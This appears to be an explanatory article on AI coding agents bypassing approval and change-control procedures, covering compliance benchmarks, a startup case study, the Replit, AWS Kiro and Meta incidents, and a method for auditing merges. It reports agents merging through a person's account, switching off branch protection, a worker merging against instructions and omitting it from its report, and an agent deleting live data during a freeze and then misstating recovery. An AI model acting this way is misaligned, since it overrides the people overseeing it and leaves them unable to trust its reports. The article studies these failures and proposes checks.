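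The models solved between 75 and 94 per cent of the issues but broke 43.1 per cent of the rules that applied. The prompt included the documentation's location and an instruction to read it first, but the models tried to open it in only 28.9 per cent of runs. When Dang and colleagues put all the rules in one local file, the models usually read it but still broke about 34 per cent of them. Compliance was lowest for rules about AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing the use of AI. With the original documentation, it was 15 to 21 per cent for these rules. Compliance reached 84 per cent for rules about language and framework style, probably because models write conventional code anyway.

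In the SWE-CC runs that solved the issue, 50.3 per cent of violations were visible only in the session history and not in the final submission, for example when an agent committed code without first running the tests. These figures are approximate. Reviewers accepted 87.2 per cent of the 150 checking programs they examined, and Dang and colleagues classify 64 per cent of all the checks as approximations of the written rule. Many of the rules concern formatting or documentation, such as a limit of 71 characters for the first line of a commit message.

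Yang and colleagues come closer to testing approval, because some of the rules in their benchmark reserve a step for a person. None of their four agents handed over such a step unprompted, although with so few runs the true rate could be up to about 34 per cent. Some agents were much more likely to run required tests unprompted, and GPT-5.5 did so in 92 per cent of runs. But the benchmark counted running a test as compliance even if the test failed, so this figure doesn't show whether an agent would respect a merge gate, which requires a pass.

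In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared 6,541 commits by agents in real projects with the instructions in files such as AGENTS.md. Average compliance was 59.8 per cent, and agents tended to follow an instruction either always or never. This is partly because 26.3 per cent of the instructions applied to only one commit, so their compliance could only be 0 or 100 per cent.

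The study could test only instructions that leave evidence in the commit. Running a linter, a program that checks code for common mistakes, may leave none. Of 767 instructions about building and running code that were clear and possible to follow, only 189 appeared to leave evidence that a program could check. The average is therefore weak evidence about procedural steps, even though it comes from real work.

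Other researchers score the quality of an agent's working method. *From Plan to Action* (2026) measures whether programming agents carry out the phases of a prescribed plan in the right order. *RigorBench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) scores planning, testing and recovery from errors. Madiraju and Madiraju's own framework scored 0.53 for process, against 0.40 for a basic agent, and they acknowledge that the benchmark's emphasis on planning accounts for part of the difference. Their score doesn't include approval, so an agent could plan carefully, test thoroughly and then merge its own work without review, without lowering its score.

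### Merges and tickets

No published benchmark seems to measure how often agents merge code without approval or change a running system without a ticket. The evidence on merges comes from the records of real repositories, such as the one Manji studied.

The closest benchmark is an older one. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, tested agents that work through a web browser on 375 tasks, 197 of them on the code-hosting platform GitLab. They cite GitLab's restrictions on protected branches as an example of the rules that agents had to follow. Their measure, completion under policy, gives credit only if the agent finishes the task without a single violation:

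`CuP = C × 1[ΣV = 0]`

`C` is 1 if the agent completed the task, and `ΣV` is the total number of violations. The logic is the same as in Cao and colleagues' gate, but fixed rules, rather than a judge model, check for violations. Three agents based on GPT-4o completed 24.3 per cent of tasks on average, and 15.0 per cent without a violation. The share completed without a violation fell from 18.2 per cent for tasks with one rule to 7.1 per cent for tasks with five or more, although the agents received the rules again at every step. These averages combine branch restrictions with rules about privacy, invented data and many other matters, so they don't measure how often agents merged code without approval.

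Later work has kept the principle. To test agents with reusable skills, *SkillHarness* (2026) uses the GitLab tasks and the tasks for SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) counts a strict success only if an agent passes every applicable check on the result, the steps taken and compliance with policy.

A benchmark for merges would also need to score waiting fairly. If a task counts as complete only when the new retry limit is live, an agent that opens a pull request and stops for review gets a gated score of 0, the same as an agent that pushes without approval. Levy and colleagues avoid this problem by having a simulated user automatically approve every request for consent, so an agent can ask and still finish. But instant approval removes the delay and the possibility of refusal that make real review inconvenient. A realistic test would have a simulated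 reviewer who sometimes answers late or rejects the change, and would give full marks to an agent that leaves a correct pull request waiting.

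## Agents that approve and merge through a person's account

Code-hosting platforms record every approval and merge under an account. Many coding agents have no account of their own and use the login of the developer who started them, so the platform attributes their actions to the developer. If an agent approves a change this way, anyone who later checks the record sees an ordinary approval by the developer.

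### How an agent borrows an account

On GitHub, a program can identify itself with a token, a secret string that works in place of a password. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that a token has the same rights as its owner, except for any limits set on the token. If a developer can approve her colleagues' pull requests, merge them and change branch protection, an agent with her unrestricted token can do all three. Telling the agent not to merge doesn't remove that right, because GitHub never receives the instruction.

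The Internet Engineering Task Force's standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* distinguishes impersonation from delegation when one party acts for another. In impersonation, the acting party receives the other's rights, and the system it contacts cannot tell the two apart. In delegation, the acting party keeps its own identity. An agent that uses a developer's login is impersonating the developer in this sense, even though nobody intends to deceive anyone.

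Makers of coding agents openly say that their agents act through users' accounts. Claude Code users can save a task as a routine, which runs on Anthropic's servers without asking for permission at each step. According to Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, the resulting commits and pull requests carry the user's GitHub name. By default, a routine can push only to branches with a special prefix, so it can't push everywhere the user can. Another coding agent, Amp, also pushes code and opens pull requests as the user.

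Other actions leave more evidence of an agent's involvement. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code replies to a reviewer's comment under the user's name, it labels the reply as its own. GitHub's Copilot agent appears as the author of its commits, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. Farrag and Saber point out that both of these opposite conventions are used on one platform, so a name on a commit or comment has no fixed meaning. GitHub explains that when an app acts on its platform with a user's authorization, the audit log lists the user as the actor but also records the type of token. The token type shows that a program acted, but not who decided on the action.

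If one developer's agent opens a pull request to set a new retry limit and a colleague's agent approves it through the colleague's login, separation of duties appears to hold even if neither person has read the change.

### The setting at Bashi AI

The most detailed account of this problem comes from Manji, the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers. Its product helps credit funds analyze borrowers' confidential financial documents. Prospective clients wanted to know how those documents were protected, so the company began preparing for a SOC 2 audit.

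The lead ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, in four roles:

- An orchestrator kept track of active work, wrote instructions for other sessions and ran the merges.
- A project-management session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals.
- Lane sessions each looked after one area, such as a feature or a data task.
- Workers were subagents that another session started for a single step.

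These sessions used the lead's GitHub login, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and also change branch protection. The two engineers also used agents through their own accounts, and no agent had its own GitHub identity.

The company allowed a change into the main branch or production only after an account other than the author's had approved it and it had passed a required check. It introduced this rule in stages. Until 27 September 2026, administrators could merge without approval and usually did. From 28 September to 2 October, the team worked under the rule but made exceptions during urgent security work. From 3 October, the company kept enforcement on. Manji calls the period from 28 September onward the gated phase.

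The study covers the 786 pull requests the team merged between 21 July and 16 October. To identify what agents had done, Manji searched about 2,240 session files on his machine for commands that approve or merge, then matched each command to the event that followed on GitHub. The event had to occur within ten minutes of the command, or within four hours for scripts that waited for tests to finish. A hand check of 30 randomly chosen matches found one error, in which a later agent command had performed the merge. The surviving transcripts begin on 14 September, so they cover the whole gated phase but not the first eight weeks.

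Agents took part in most of the work. Of the 786 pull requests, 229 carried an agent marker, and another 428 came from the lead's account without one. Transcripts were available for 342 of the unmarked ones, and an agent session had opened 330 of those. Even colleagues on this small team often couldn't tell whether a person or an agent had prepared a pull request from someone else's account. Asked to rate how well they knew, one engineer chose two out of five and the other chose three.

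### Approvals and merges in the lead's name

In the gated phase, the lead's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent session submitted every approval. The sessions usually used a script that first confirmed that all checks had passed on the exact revision.

The account also performed 317 of the 332 merges in that phase, excluding those of an automated dependency updater. Manji traced 310 of the 317 to sessions or to scripts that agents had written or run, and found no command that issued the other seven.

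No account can approve its own pull request, so the changes that the lead's sessions had opened needed approval from an engineer's account, and the engineers' changes often relied on approval from the lead's. Manji classified all 263 merges to the main branch from 3 October onward by the approval each depended on.

| Source of the valid approval | Who had opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
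| An engineer's account | The lead's account | 185 |
| An engineer's account | An engineer's account | 7 |
| Only the lead's account, through a session | An engineer's account, with agent markers | 57 |
| Only the lead's account, through a session | An engineer's account, without markers | 14 |

All 263 changes had the required approval and a passing check on the revision that was merged. But 71 of them, or 27 per cent, depended entirely on an approval that an agent had submitted in the lead's name. In 57 of those, markers show that an agent had also worked on the change, though GitHub still shows one person's change and another person's approval. Agents may also have worked on the 14 without markers, because the engineers marked their use of agents inconsistently.

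By 16 October, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production, where an auditor would normally look. Manji expects an auditor to conclude that the technical lead approved them, and plans to disclose in the company's description of its controls that agents submitted the approvals.

### The unknown decision

The lead designed the workflow that produced the 71 approvals. He made some of the decisions himself and had a session pass them on, and he left the rest to sessions instructed to review the change critically. He kept no record of which were which, and both kinds of approval look identical on GitHub.

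The transcripts show that a session reviewed the code and sent the approval, but not whether the lead read the change, accepted the session's recommendation or never considered it. So the number of approvals without a human decision could be anywhere from none to 71, and further analysis of the same records won't produce a better estimate.

Whether a bypass occurred depends on who decided to approve the change. If the lead decided and a session clicked the button for him, the second party had accepted the change, and the only problem is poor evidence. If a session decided alone, the approval existed only on the record, unless the company had agreed beforehand that agents could accept such changes. An auditor would take the company's promise of non-author approval to mean approval by a second person.

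The lead can reasonably be held responsible for the outcome, since he set up the sessions and gave them his login, but that doesn't mean he considered each change. If the retry limit had been merged this way, he would have had to justify to customers a risk of double charges that he might never have seen. Farrag and Saber cite the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for this position, a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a failure he had little control over.

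The engineers' approvals raise a milder version of the question. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings, read the exact text and decided whether to post it. This keeps the decision with a person, but someone who checks an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed. The study also has no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so the 192 merges that relied on their approvals have not been verified as human-approved.

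Even a clear human decision was not always followed at the merge. Around the end of the study, the same engineer approved two pull requests on the written condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no separate state for a conditional approval, so both counted as full approvals. Both were merged through the lead's account without the fix.

### Changes to the rule itself

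The lead's login could administer branch protection, so any session using it could suspend the rule it was working under. Sessions did so several times.

The first concerned administrator enforcement, the setting that makes branch protection apply to administrators too. On the afternoon of 25 September, one session switched it on, and another switched it off about an hour later. The second session and its workers used administrator rights to merge nine unapproved pull requests. The setting was back in place two hours and sixteen minutes after its removal.

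On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the requirement ten seconds later. From 30 September to 1 October, during the urgent security work, scripts turned off administrator enforcement just before individual merges and restored it straight afterwards. Manji counts 17 merges into protected branches that broke the company's rule between 28 September and 2 October, including the one on 29 September. The other 16 took place under a recorded emergency change. Thirteen of the 17 received approval afterwards, and four never did.

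Agent sessions made every change to the protection settings recorded in the transcripts, but the transcripts would not include changes someone made by hand in GitHub's web interface. The settings page shows only the current state, so it would not have revealed any of these episodes. The company's GitHub plan did not include programmatic access to the audit log, so the history depends on the transcripts and the team's own change log.

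As Manji acknowledges, an administrator who can approve, merge and switch off protection can override the control alone, with or without agents. The agents reduced the effort involved. A person has several moments to reconsider while opening the settings, removing a requirement, merging and restoring the requirement, whereas a script does the whole sequence in seconds and can repeat it for the next merge.

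The transcripts show no further suspension of the approval or test requirement from 3 October onward. However, the lead's login still had permission to suspend either requirement, and the agents were still using that login three days after the study ended. The main branch's perfect record in those two weeks therefore depended partly on the agents not using that permission.

### What the lead had set up and what he had not

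It would be wrong to describe all of this as agents acting on their own initiative. The lead had asked for much of it.

| What sessions did through the lead's account | What the lead had arranged |
|---|---|
| Submitted approvals after an agent's review and passing checks | The intended workflow, without a record of who made each decision |
| Merged approved pull requests | The intended workflow |
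| Lifted administrator enforcement on 25 September | Not clear from the study, and the company's rule was not yet in force |
| Set the required approvals to zero on 29 September | A deliberate exception, a day before the recorded emergency change began |
| Lifted administrator enforcement around merges from 30 September | Exceptions under a recorded emergency change |
| Merged two pull requests during a research task on 19 August | Nothing, since the worker had instructions to take no action |

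The last row is the clearest case of an agent exceeding its instructions. The lead's side started a worker to do research and explicitly told it to report back without acting. The worker merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. Its report did not mention the merges, and the team discovered them through a routine query.

The worker had received the instruction, so lack of access to the rule cannot explain the merge. It is now impossible to establish whether the worker lost the instruction along the way, gave priority to another goal or saw no harm in merging. The transcripts from August no longer exist, and the account comes from an incident record that the team wrote on the same day.

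The worker could merge because it shared a login with the orchestrator, whose job was to merge. The team later gave sessions separate working copies of the code, which stopped them from switching each other's branches but didn't change what they could do on GitHub. Since 3 October, branch protection has blocked unapproved merges into the main branch, but a research worker could still merge an approved pull request, whatever its instructions were.

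The team usually responded to such mistakes by writing another instruction. Between 21 September and 8 October, it added 45 standing corrections to memory files for later sessions to read. Only three had a technical mechanism behind them, seven had one in part, and the other 35 were text alone. The exact split is uncertain because Manji used a model to help classify the corrections and nobody repeated the classification independently, but most corrections clearly depended on later sessions reading and obeying them.

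### How far the findings reach

The records come from one startup with one repository and three people, and the fully enforced period lasted only two weeks. Sessions submitted all 86 approvals because the lead had organized the work that way, so the figure doesn't show how common the practice is elsewhere.

Manji also directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the study with help from Claude. He manages the two engineers whose answers he reports, so they may have been less critical. No auditor has assessed the evidence, so his expectations about an audit are informed guesses.

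These problems affect some findings more than others. The counts of approvals and merges come from GitHub, and the command matching did well in the hand check. The explanations of why protection changed rely more on the team's change log, which agents helped write and which wrongly listed four merges as having passed their tests. The research-worker incident has the least support, because only the team's own note of it survives.

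Most of these objections do not undermine the central finding, because it concerns what is missing from the records. If anything, the lead's closeness to the work strengthens it, since he had the transcripts, administrator rights and his own memory and still could not say which approvals had been his decisions. An outside auditor would have less to work with. Manji also cites Chung and Hassan, who had already noted in a study of 29,585 agent pull requests that public repositories record who carried out a merge but not who decided on it.

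### A second case, from a personal project

A developer writing on the blog of the software company Karakun ran into the account problem in a much simpler setting. During routine maintenance on two personal repositories, Claude Code wrote a script to tidy a configuration file, then wrote a test for it. When the test loaded the script, the script ran for real and pushed a broken configuration to both main branches.

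The agent tried to undo the damage using copies of the repositories that lacked their earlier history. In those copies, undoing the latest commit meant deleting every file. It committed the result without inspecting it and pushed again, which removed 151 files from one main branch and 723 from the other. One of the pushes started a production deployment, but the empty project failed to build and the live site stayed up. The agent restored both repositories before telling the developer what had happened.

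The developer had deliberately left these branches unprotected, so the pushes broke no platform rule, but the changes were plainly wrong. As in Bashi AI's case, the agent used a person's credential. It pushed as the developer, so the server could not treat the two differently. Branch protection would have blocked both the developer and the agent, but an exemption for the developer's account would also have let the agent through.

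The developer later tested whether a written rule could make up for this. When instructed to use pull requests, the agent put a routine change on a separate branch. The developer then told it that production was down, the team was blocked and it should fix the problem immediately. In two of seven runs, the agent pushed straight to the main branch. Both times the fix was correct and the agent had verified it. Seven runs by one developer are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that an agent can make an unauthorized emergency exception to a rule in its instructions when its login allows it.

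## Agents that change live systems without a ticket or second approval

When an agent changes a running system directly, it may leave no commit, as a push to the main branch would, and branch protection can't block the change. For example, if a shop's payment service reads its retry limit from a configuration console, an agent with access to the console can raise the limit with one command, and the new limit will apply to the next failed payment.

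### What normally comes before a change to production

An engineer who wants to change production, the systems that serve real customers, usually needs an approved change ticket. In some companies the deployment software checks for the ticket and does not run without one. In others the ticket is in a separate system, and the company relies on the engineer to open it before making the change.

A change freeze is a period in which nobody may change production, or a named part of it, except in a declared emergency. Retailers often freeze their systems before the busiest shopping days, and engineers may call a freeze while they investigate a fault. Some freezes are only announcements, which work if everyone reads and obeys them. An administrator can also enforce a freeze by switching off deployments and withdrawing permission to make changes. Enforcement has to cover every route to production,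 because someone with the database password can still make changes while deployments are off.

A second person can review and approve the exact command an engineer wants to run, or can approve her access to the system for a limited time, in which case the approver may never see what she does there. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a system in which its operators receive short-lived credentials, software monitors everything they do, and sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. The description is about protecting customers' data, so it doesn't show that every internal AWS system works this way.

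An agent using an engineer's credentials can run any command those credentials permit, even without a ticket or during a change freeze, unless someone has connected the database or cloud platform to the ticket system and the freeze calendar. The credentials often permit commands that the procedure does not allow, and the company relies on the engineer to know which ones.

### Replit and the freeze that existed only in words

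The best-known case of an agent breaking a freeze happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while the project was under a "code and action freeze".

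The agent ran `npm run db:push`, according to Heise's *Artificial intelligence*. A command with that name usually changes a database's structure to match the code, and it can delete tables in the process. The project's replit.md file contained instructions for the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show each proposed change first. SaaStr also counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

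The agent acted without Lemkin's permission despite written instructions, and no software enforced the freeze. The agent had direct access to the production database while it was developing the app. Replit also used that database for previews and testing, which Lemkin hadn't expected, so even a command intended for a test would have changed live data.

The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty. This is poor evidence of the cause, since the agent's other explanations were unreliable. It told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but the restore function worked when he tried it, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The public record consists mainly of Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence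 of events, so outsiders can't check whether the freeze instruction was still in the model's context when it ran the command.

The Stack also doubted that a quickly built trial project was really production. Heise reports that Lemkin called it a demo app, but it held real data, and he estimated that he lost about 100 hours of work. The case is therefore better evidence of how an agent treats a freeze than of how a company with established procedures loses data.

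Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He promised Lemkin a refund and, as NDTV reported, an investigation. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones and to build a mode that let users plan with the agent without it changing the code. On 20 July, Lemkin tried to impose another freeze. He wrote that such tools had no way to enforce one, and that the agent broke this freeze too, seconds after he posted the complaint.

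Separating the databases addresses the problem more directly than another warning would. According to Replit's current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses its own. An agent that ignores a freeze during development can still damage the test data, but it can no longer reach the live data through that connection.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

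Replit's customer was experimenting alone, but the next widely reported case involved professional engineers at AWS and Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, which the company also sells to customers. In mid-December 2025, an outage hit Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers their spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* made the case public in February 2026, relying on four people familiar with the matter and on other employees. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

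| Point | The newspaper's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | Neither confirmed nor denied the deletion in its published reply |
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | An "extremely limited event" in one service and one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
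| Permissions | The company's AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" because of a misconfigured role |
| Second approval | The engineers did not need one, although they normally would | Made peer review mandatory for production access afterwards |
| Cause | Engineers let an agent resolve an issue without intervening | User error, which could occur with any tool or by hand |

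Both accounts describe an engineer whose access was too broad, and neither claims that Kiro bypassed a technical barrier. Amazon is right that the same role would have let a person do the same damage by hand, but an engineer who meant to fix a fault in a reporting service would probably have hesitated before deleting its whole environment. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its replies included no figures.

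No second person approved the work, and according to the newspaper, nothing required that approval when the engineers started Kiro on it, so the agent had no approval step to bypass. Some later reports leave this out. The Stack, for example, wrote that Kiro had "accidentally bypassed approval steps", which attributes more to the agent than the original sources did. Neither the newspaper nor Amazon has said whether the work had a change ticket.

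Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorization before it acts, unless the user configures it otherwise. Such permission settings can stop a bad command, but the request goes to the engineer using the tool. If she agrees, she has approved her own work, and separation of duties still requires approval from someone else.

Amazon has not published its internal postmortem, which is the fullest record of what went wrong. It may show what the engineer asked for, whether Kiro requested permission to delete the environment, and who agreed. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether Kiro deleted the environment on its own or the engineer accepted its proposal too quickly.

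Amazon responded with staff training and, more importantly, mandatory peer review. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that introducing these measures only after the outage fits badly with the claim of simple user error. This argument has some merit, because correcting one misconfigured role would not have required a new review rule. But companies often add a second safeguard when the first one fails, so the new rule does not amount to an admission that the AI tool was at fault. In TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, took the similar view that nobody should have that much access to production without peer review, with or without AI.

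The new rule's effectiveness depends on what the reviewer sees. Amazon requires "peer review for production access", which could mean that a colleague approves the engineer's access but not her commands. A colleague who approved access to repair a cost report might not know that an agent was about to delete the environment, especially if the agent decided to do so after the approval.

The newspaper's sources also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon therefore accepts that a second event occurred, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about which part of the company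 it affected. The newspaper's sources say the engineers did not need a second approval in that case either, but too little is public to determine what procedure they should have followed.

### The disputed sign-off rule at Amazon

In March 2026, after Amazon's retail website and app had gone down for nearly six hours, the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the incidents' characteristics, and new uses of generative AI without established safeguards as a contributing factor. According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, also wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

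Amazon denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed this approval, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). In its own post, Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It also said that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved AI tools, none involved AI-written code, and AWS was not affected. The post noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

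The internal documents don't settle the dispute, partly because they changed. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document prepared for the meeting, and that the second lacked the reference to generative AI. She also cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail site. The public evidence doesn't show whether the sign-off rule was a proposal that Amazon dropped or whether the note described a narrower practice than the newspaper understood.

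NDTV, citing Business Insider, also described a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems, under which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deployment. Amazon's denial concerned special rules for people using AI tools, so a requirement for every change to those systems would be compatible with it. Such a requirement would also be easier to enforce, because software can count reviews. A rule for AI-assisted changes depends on knowing which changes are AI-assisted, and Manji's colleagues often couldn't tell. There is a separate dispute over whether a person should have to sign off every such change.

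### When the agent gives advice and a person makes the change

The only retail incident that Amazon connects to AI happened differently from the AWS outage. An engineer made the mistake by following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the tool itself changed nothing. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the engineering team's error have a wider impact than it should have, and it updated its internal guidance. Amazon didn't explain in its post whether anyone else had to approve what the engineer did.

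A case at Meta in the same month is better documented. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze it. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, a technology news outlet that saw internal messages and an incident report. Another employee acted on the answer, which was partly wrong. Futurism reports that for almost two hours, engineers could see sensitive company and user data they were not authorized to view. Meta classified the incident as SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale.

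Meta confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data. A spokesperson said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson added that the employee knew from a footer that the answer came from a bot, and that the engineer who acted on it would have prevented the exposure by making further checks.

Meta's reply is right about the technical change, which a person made, but it leaves out that nobody approved the post. Even a reader who knew that a bot had written the post might easily have assumed that the engineer who ran the agent had checked it. The agent bypassed approval if the engineer had told it to wait or if Meta's rules required it to. The published accounts don't mention such an instruction or rule, or any software that would have held the post back.

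The later step, when the engineer acted on the advice and exposed the data, matters more for change control. Many companies would want a ticket or a second approver before anyone is given access to restricted data. Meta's mention of "other checks" suggests that the engineer could have done more, but doesn't show whether any check was mandatory. If one was, a person bypassed it; otherwise the procedure had a gap, and bad advice from a human colleague could have led to the same exposure.

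This incident was unusually well documented. The forum thread preserved the question, the agent's answer and the label identifying the answer as automated, and the incident report covered what followed. An investigator could trace the exposure back to the advice, which Bashi AI's approval records did not allow. A control that inspects only the agent's commands would not have stopped the change in either case, because the agent didn't issue it. A second engineer reviewing the change itself could have asked where the instructions came from.

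### Deleted data in other businesses

Similar reports have continued to appear, many with less detail. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, Mallett (2026) reported in April that an agent in the coding tool Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had deleted the finished season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, after the production company Mastiff gave it access to a server. The raw footage survived, but the backup system failed, so the team has to edit the season again. The broadcaster TV4 has postponed the show from 22 November to 2027, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*.

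TV4 confirmed that the files were lost and blamed human factors and the failed backup. Its program director did not completely rule out that AI was involved. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, nobody has reported what the agent's job on the server was, and TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private. It is therefore unclear whether deletions on that server needed approval, so the case can't yet count as a bypass. It shows that agents can have access to valuable production files in businesses that may not have the change procedures of a software company.

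### Why public cases say little about frequency

All these incidents became public because something went wrong. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, covers a much larger collection of cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news summary, gives the main figures. Cyera examined 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. It found actual damage in 137 cases, including 65 in which an agent deleted data. In almost all cases, the agent had access to a command line or code repository and did not ask for confirmation before running dangerous commands.

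Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. The company sells security products for AI, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The estimate also assumes that people would have read the requests and refused the harmful ones. In the AWS case, an engineer who trusted Kiro might have approved the request.

A larger collection of incidents still can't show how often agents skip procedures. Calculating that rate would require the total number of changes that agents made to live systems and the number that lacked a required step, including those that worked. An incident is reported only if someone notices a problem and writes about it publicly, although the problem need not cause harm. Many of the company cases in Cyera's collection involved no recorded damage.

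Surveys include people whose systems never failed, but their questions cover a slightly different practice. TechTarget cites a January 2026 report from SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, in which 48 per cent of 1,100 developers said they always checked AI-generated code before committing it. Developers can check their own agent's code without obtaining a ticket or a colleague's approval, and the question didn't cover commands on live systems.

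The public cases are also likely to overstate how often a skipped step leads to disaster, since nobody has a reason to look for the ticket behind a correct change. If an agent raised the shop's retry limit through the configuration console and no customer was charged twice, the change would not appear in any incident collection, and the manager responsible for payments might never learn about it.

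## Finding changes that skipped the procedure

When changes pass through a code repository, an organization can find skipped steps without waiting for an incident, because the platform records the time of every review, test run and merge. A program can check which past merges had an approval and a passing test beforehand.

An agent can turn off branch protection for a single merge, as happened at Bashi AI, so checking that it is on today doesn't show whether earlier changes skipped the procedure.

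### Testing a merge from its records

Manji's test takes one merged pull request at a time and looks for two things: an approval from an account other than the author's, and a passing run of the required check. Both must come before the merge, and both must apply to the exact revision that entered the branch. He calls this combination the core gate property. If `h` is the last commit of the pull request and `m` is the time of the merge, the calculation is:

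```
approved = at least one review has
             the state "approved",
             an account other than the author's,
             a time before m, and
             the commit h

runs     = all runs of the required check on h that started before m
checked  = runs is not empty, and the latest run in it
             succeeded and finished before m

core gate property = approved AND checked
```

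The commit `h` is the last one on the pull request's own branch. If GitHub squashes the pull request, it combines its commits into a new one on the main branch, and no earlier approval or test run refers to that new commit.

Only each reviewer's latest review before the merge counts, so a reviewer who approves and then asks for changes has withdrawn the approval. Approvals that GitHub has dismissed don't count either. On Bashi AI's protected branches, GitHub dismissed an approval whenever a later commit changed the revision. From 28 September onward, it dismissed 106 approvals this way, on 84 of 332 pull requests. Dismissed approvals stay in the history, so anyone who counts every approval in an exported list will count too many.

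The program also has to request every run of the check. By default, GitHub returns only the latest run, so a rerun after the merge would hide the result from the time of the merge. For Bashi AI's 786 pull requests, the calculation takes about a thousand read-only requests, so a team could run it on a schedule.

Because the test starts from merged pull requests, it can't find a change that never had one. The agent that pushed the shop's new retry limit straight to the main branch would not appear in the results. Manji looked for such changes by comparing the history of the main and production branches with the list of merged pull requests. Seven commits had reached the main branch directly, all in the first two days, while the team was setting up the repository. A change made through a configuration console would be missing from both the branch history and the list of pull requests. To find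 it, someone would have to compare the live system's logs with the change tickets.

### Seven merges in 58 seconds

On 14 October, Bashi AI's agents had finished a redesign of the product's front end. They had built it as a stack of eight pull requests, with #1337 at the bottom and #1345 at the top. Each proposed a merge into the branch of the one below it, except #1337, which proposed a merge into the main branch. One engineer approved all eight between 17:05 and 17:15 UTC.

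The orchestrator, the session that ran the merges, had planned to fold the upper seven into #1337 and merge the result into the main branch after a final review. At 17:16:43 it ran one command that merged the seven from the top down through the lead's account. The first merge happened at 17:16:47 and the last at 17:17:45.

| | #1345 | #1344 | #1337 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged into | Branch of #1344 | Branch of #1343 | Main branch |
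| Approval | 17:05–17:15, for the merged revision | 17:05–17:15, for an earlier revision | 17:51:59, for the merged revision |
| Check on the merged revision started | 16:21:21 | 17:27:29 | 18:06:05 |
| Merge | 17:16:47 | 17:16:56 | 18:06:44 |
| `approved` | True | False | True |
| `checked` | True | False | True |
| Core gate property | Holds | Fails | Holds |

Both conditions are true for #1345. Nothing had changed since its approval, and the check had started almost an hour before the merge and passed.

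Merging #1345 added a new commit to the branch of #1344, and nine seconds later the command merged #1344 as well. The engineer had approved #1344 a few minutes earlier, before the new commit was added. Nobody had approved the new revision, and the check on it started more than ten minutes after the merge, so both conditions are false. The same thing happened to the five pull requests below it. The checks on all six eventually passed, but only after the pull requests had been merged.

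GitHub allowed these merges because Bashi AI protected only its main and production branches. That protection did apply to #1337, which went into the main branch. The merges had changed its revision too, so GitHub dismissed the engineer's earlier approval. The engineer approved the new revision, the check ran for 25 seconds and passed, and the merge followed 14 seconds later. The combined change, 1,325 lines across 56 files, therefore entered the main branch with all the required evidence.

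The company's rule did not cover these branches, so the six failures were not bypasses. Combining a stack on working branches and reviewing the final result is a reasonable way to work. The test finds merges that lack evidence, and someone must then check them against the rule that applied. The six merges could still confuse an auditor, who would see the technical lead merging changes on outdated approvals. The records also can't show whether the engineer examined the combined change as closely as the eight separate approvals suggest.

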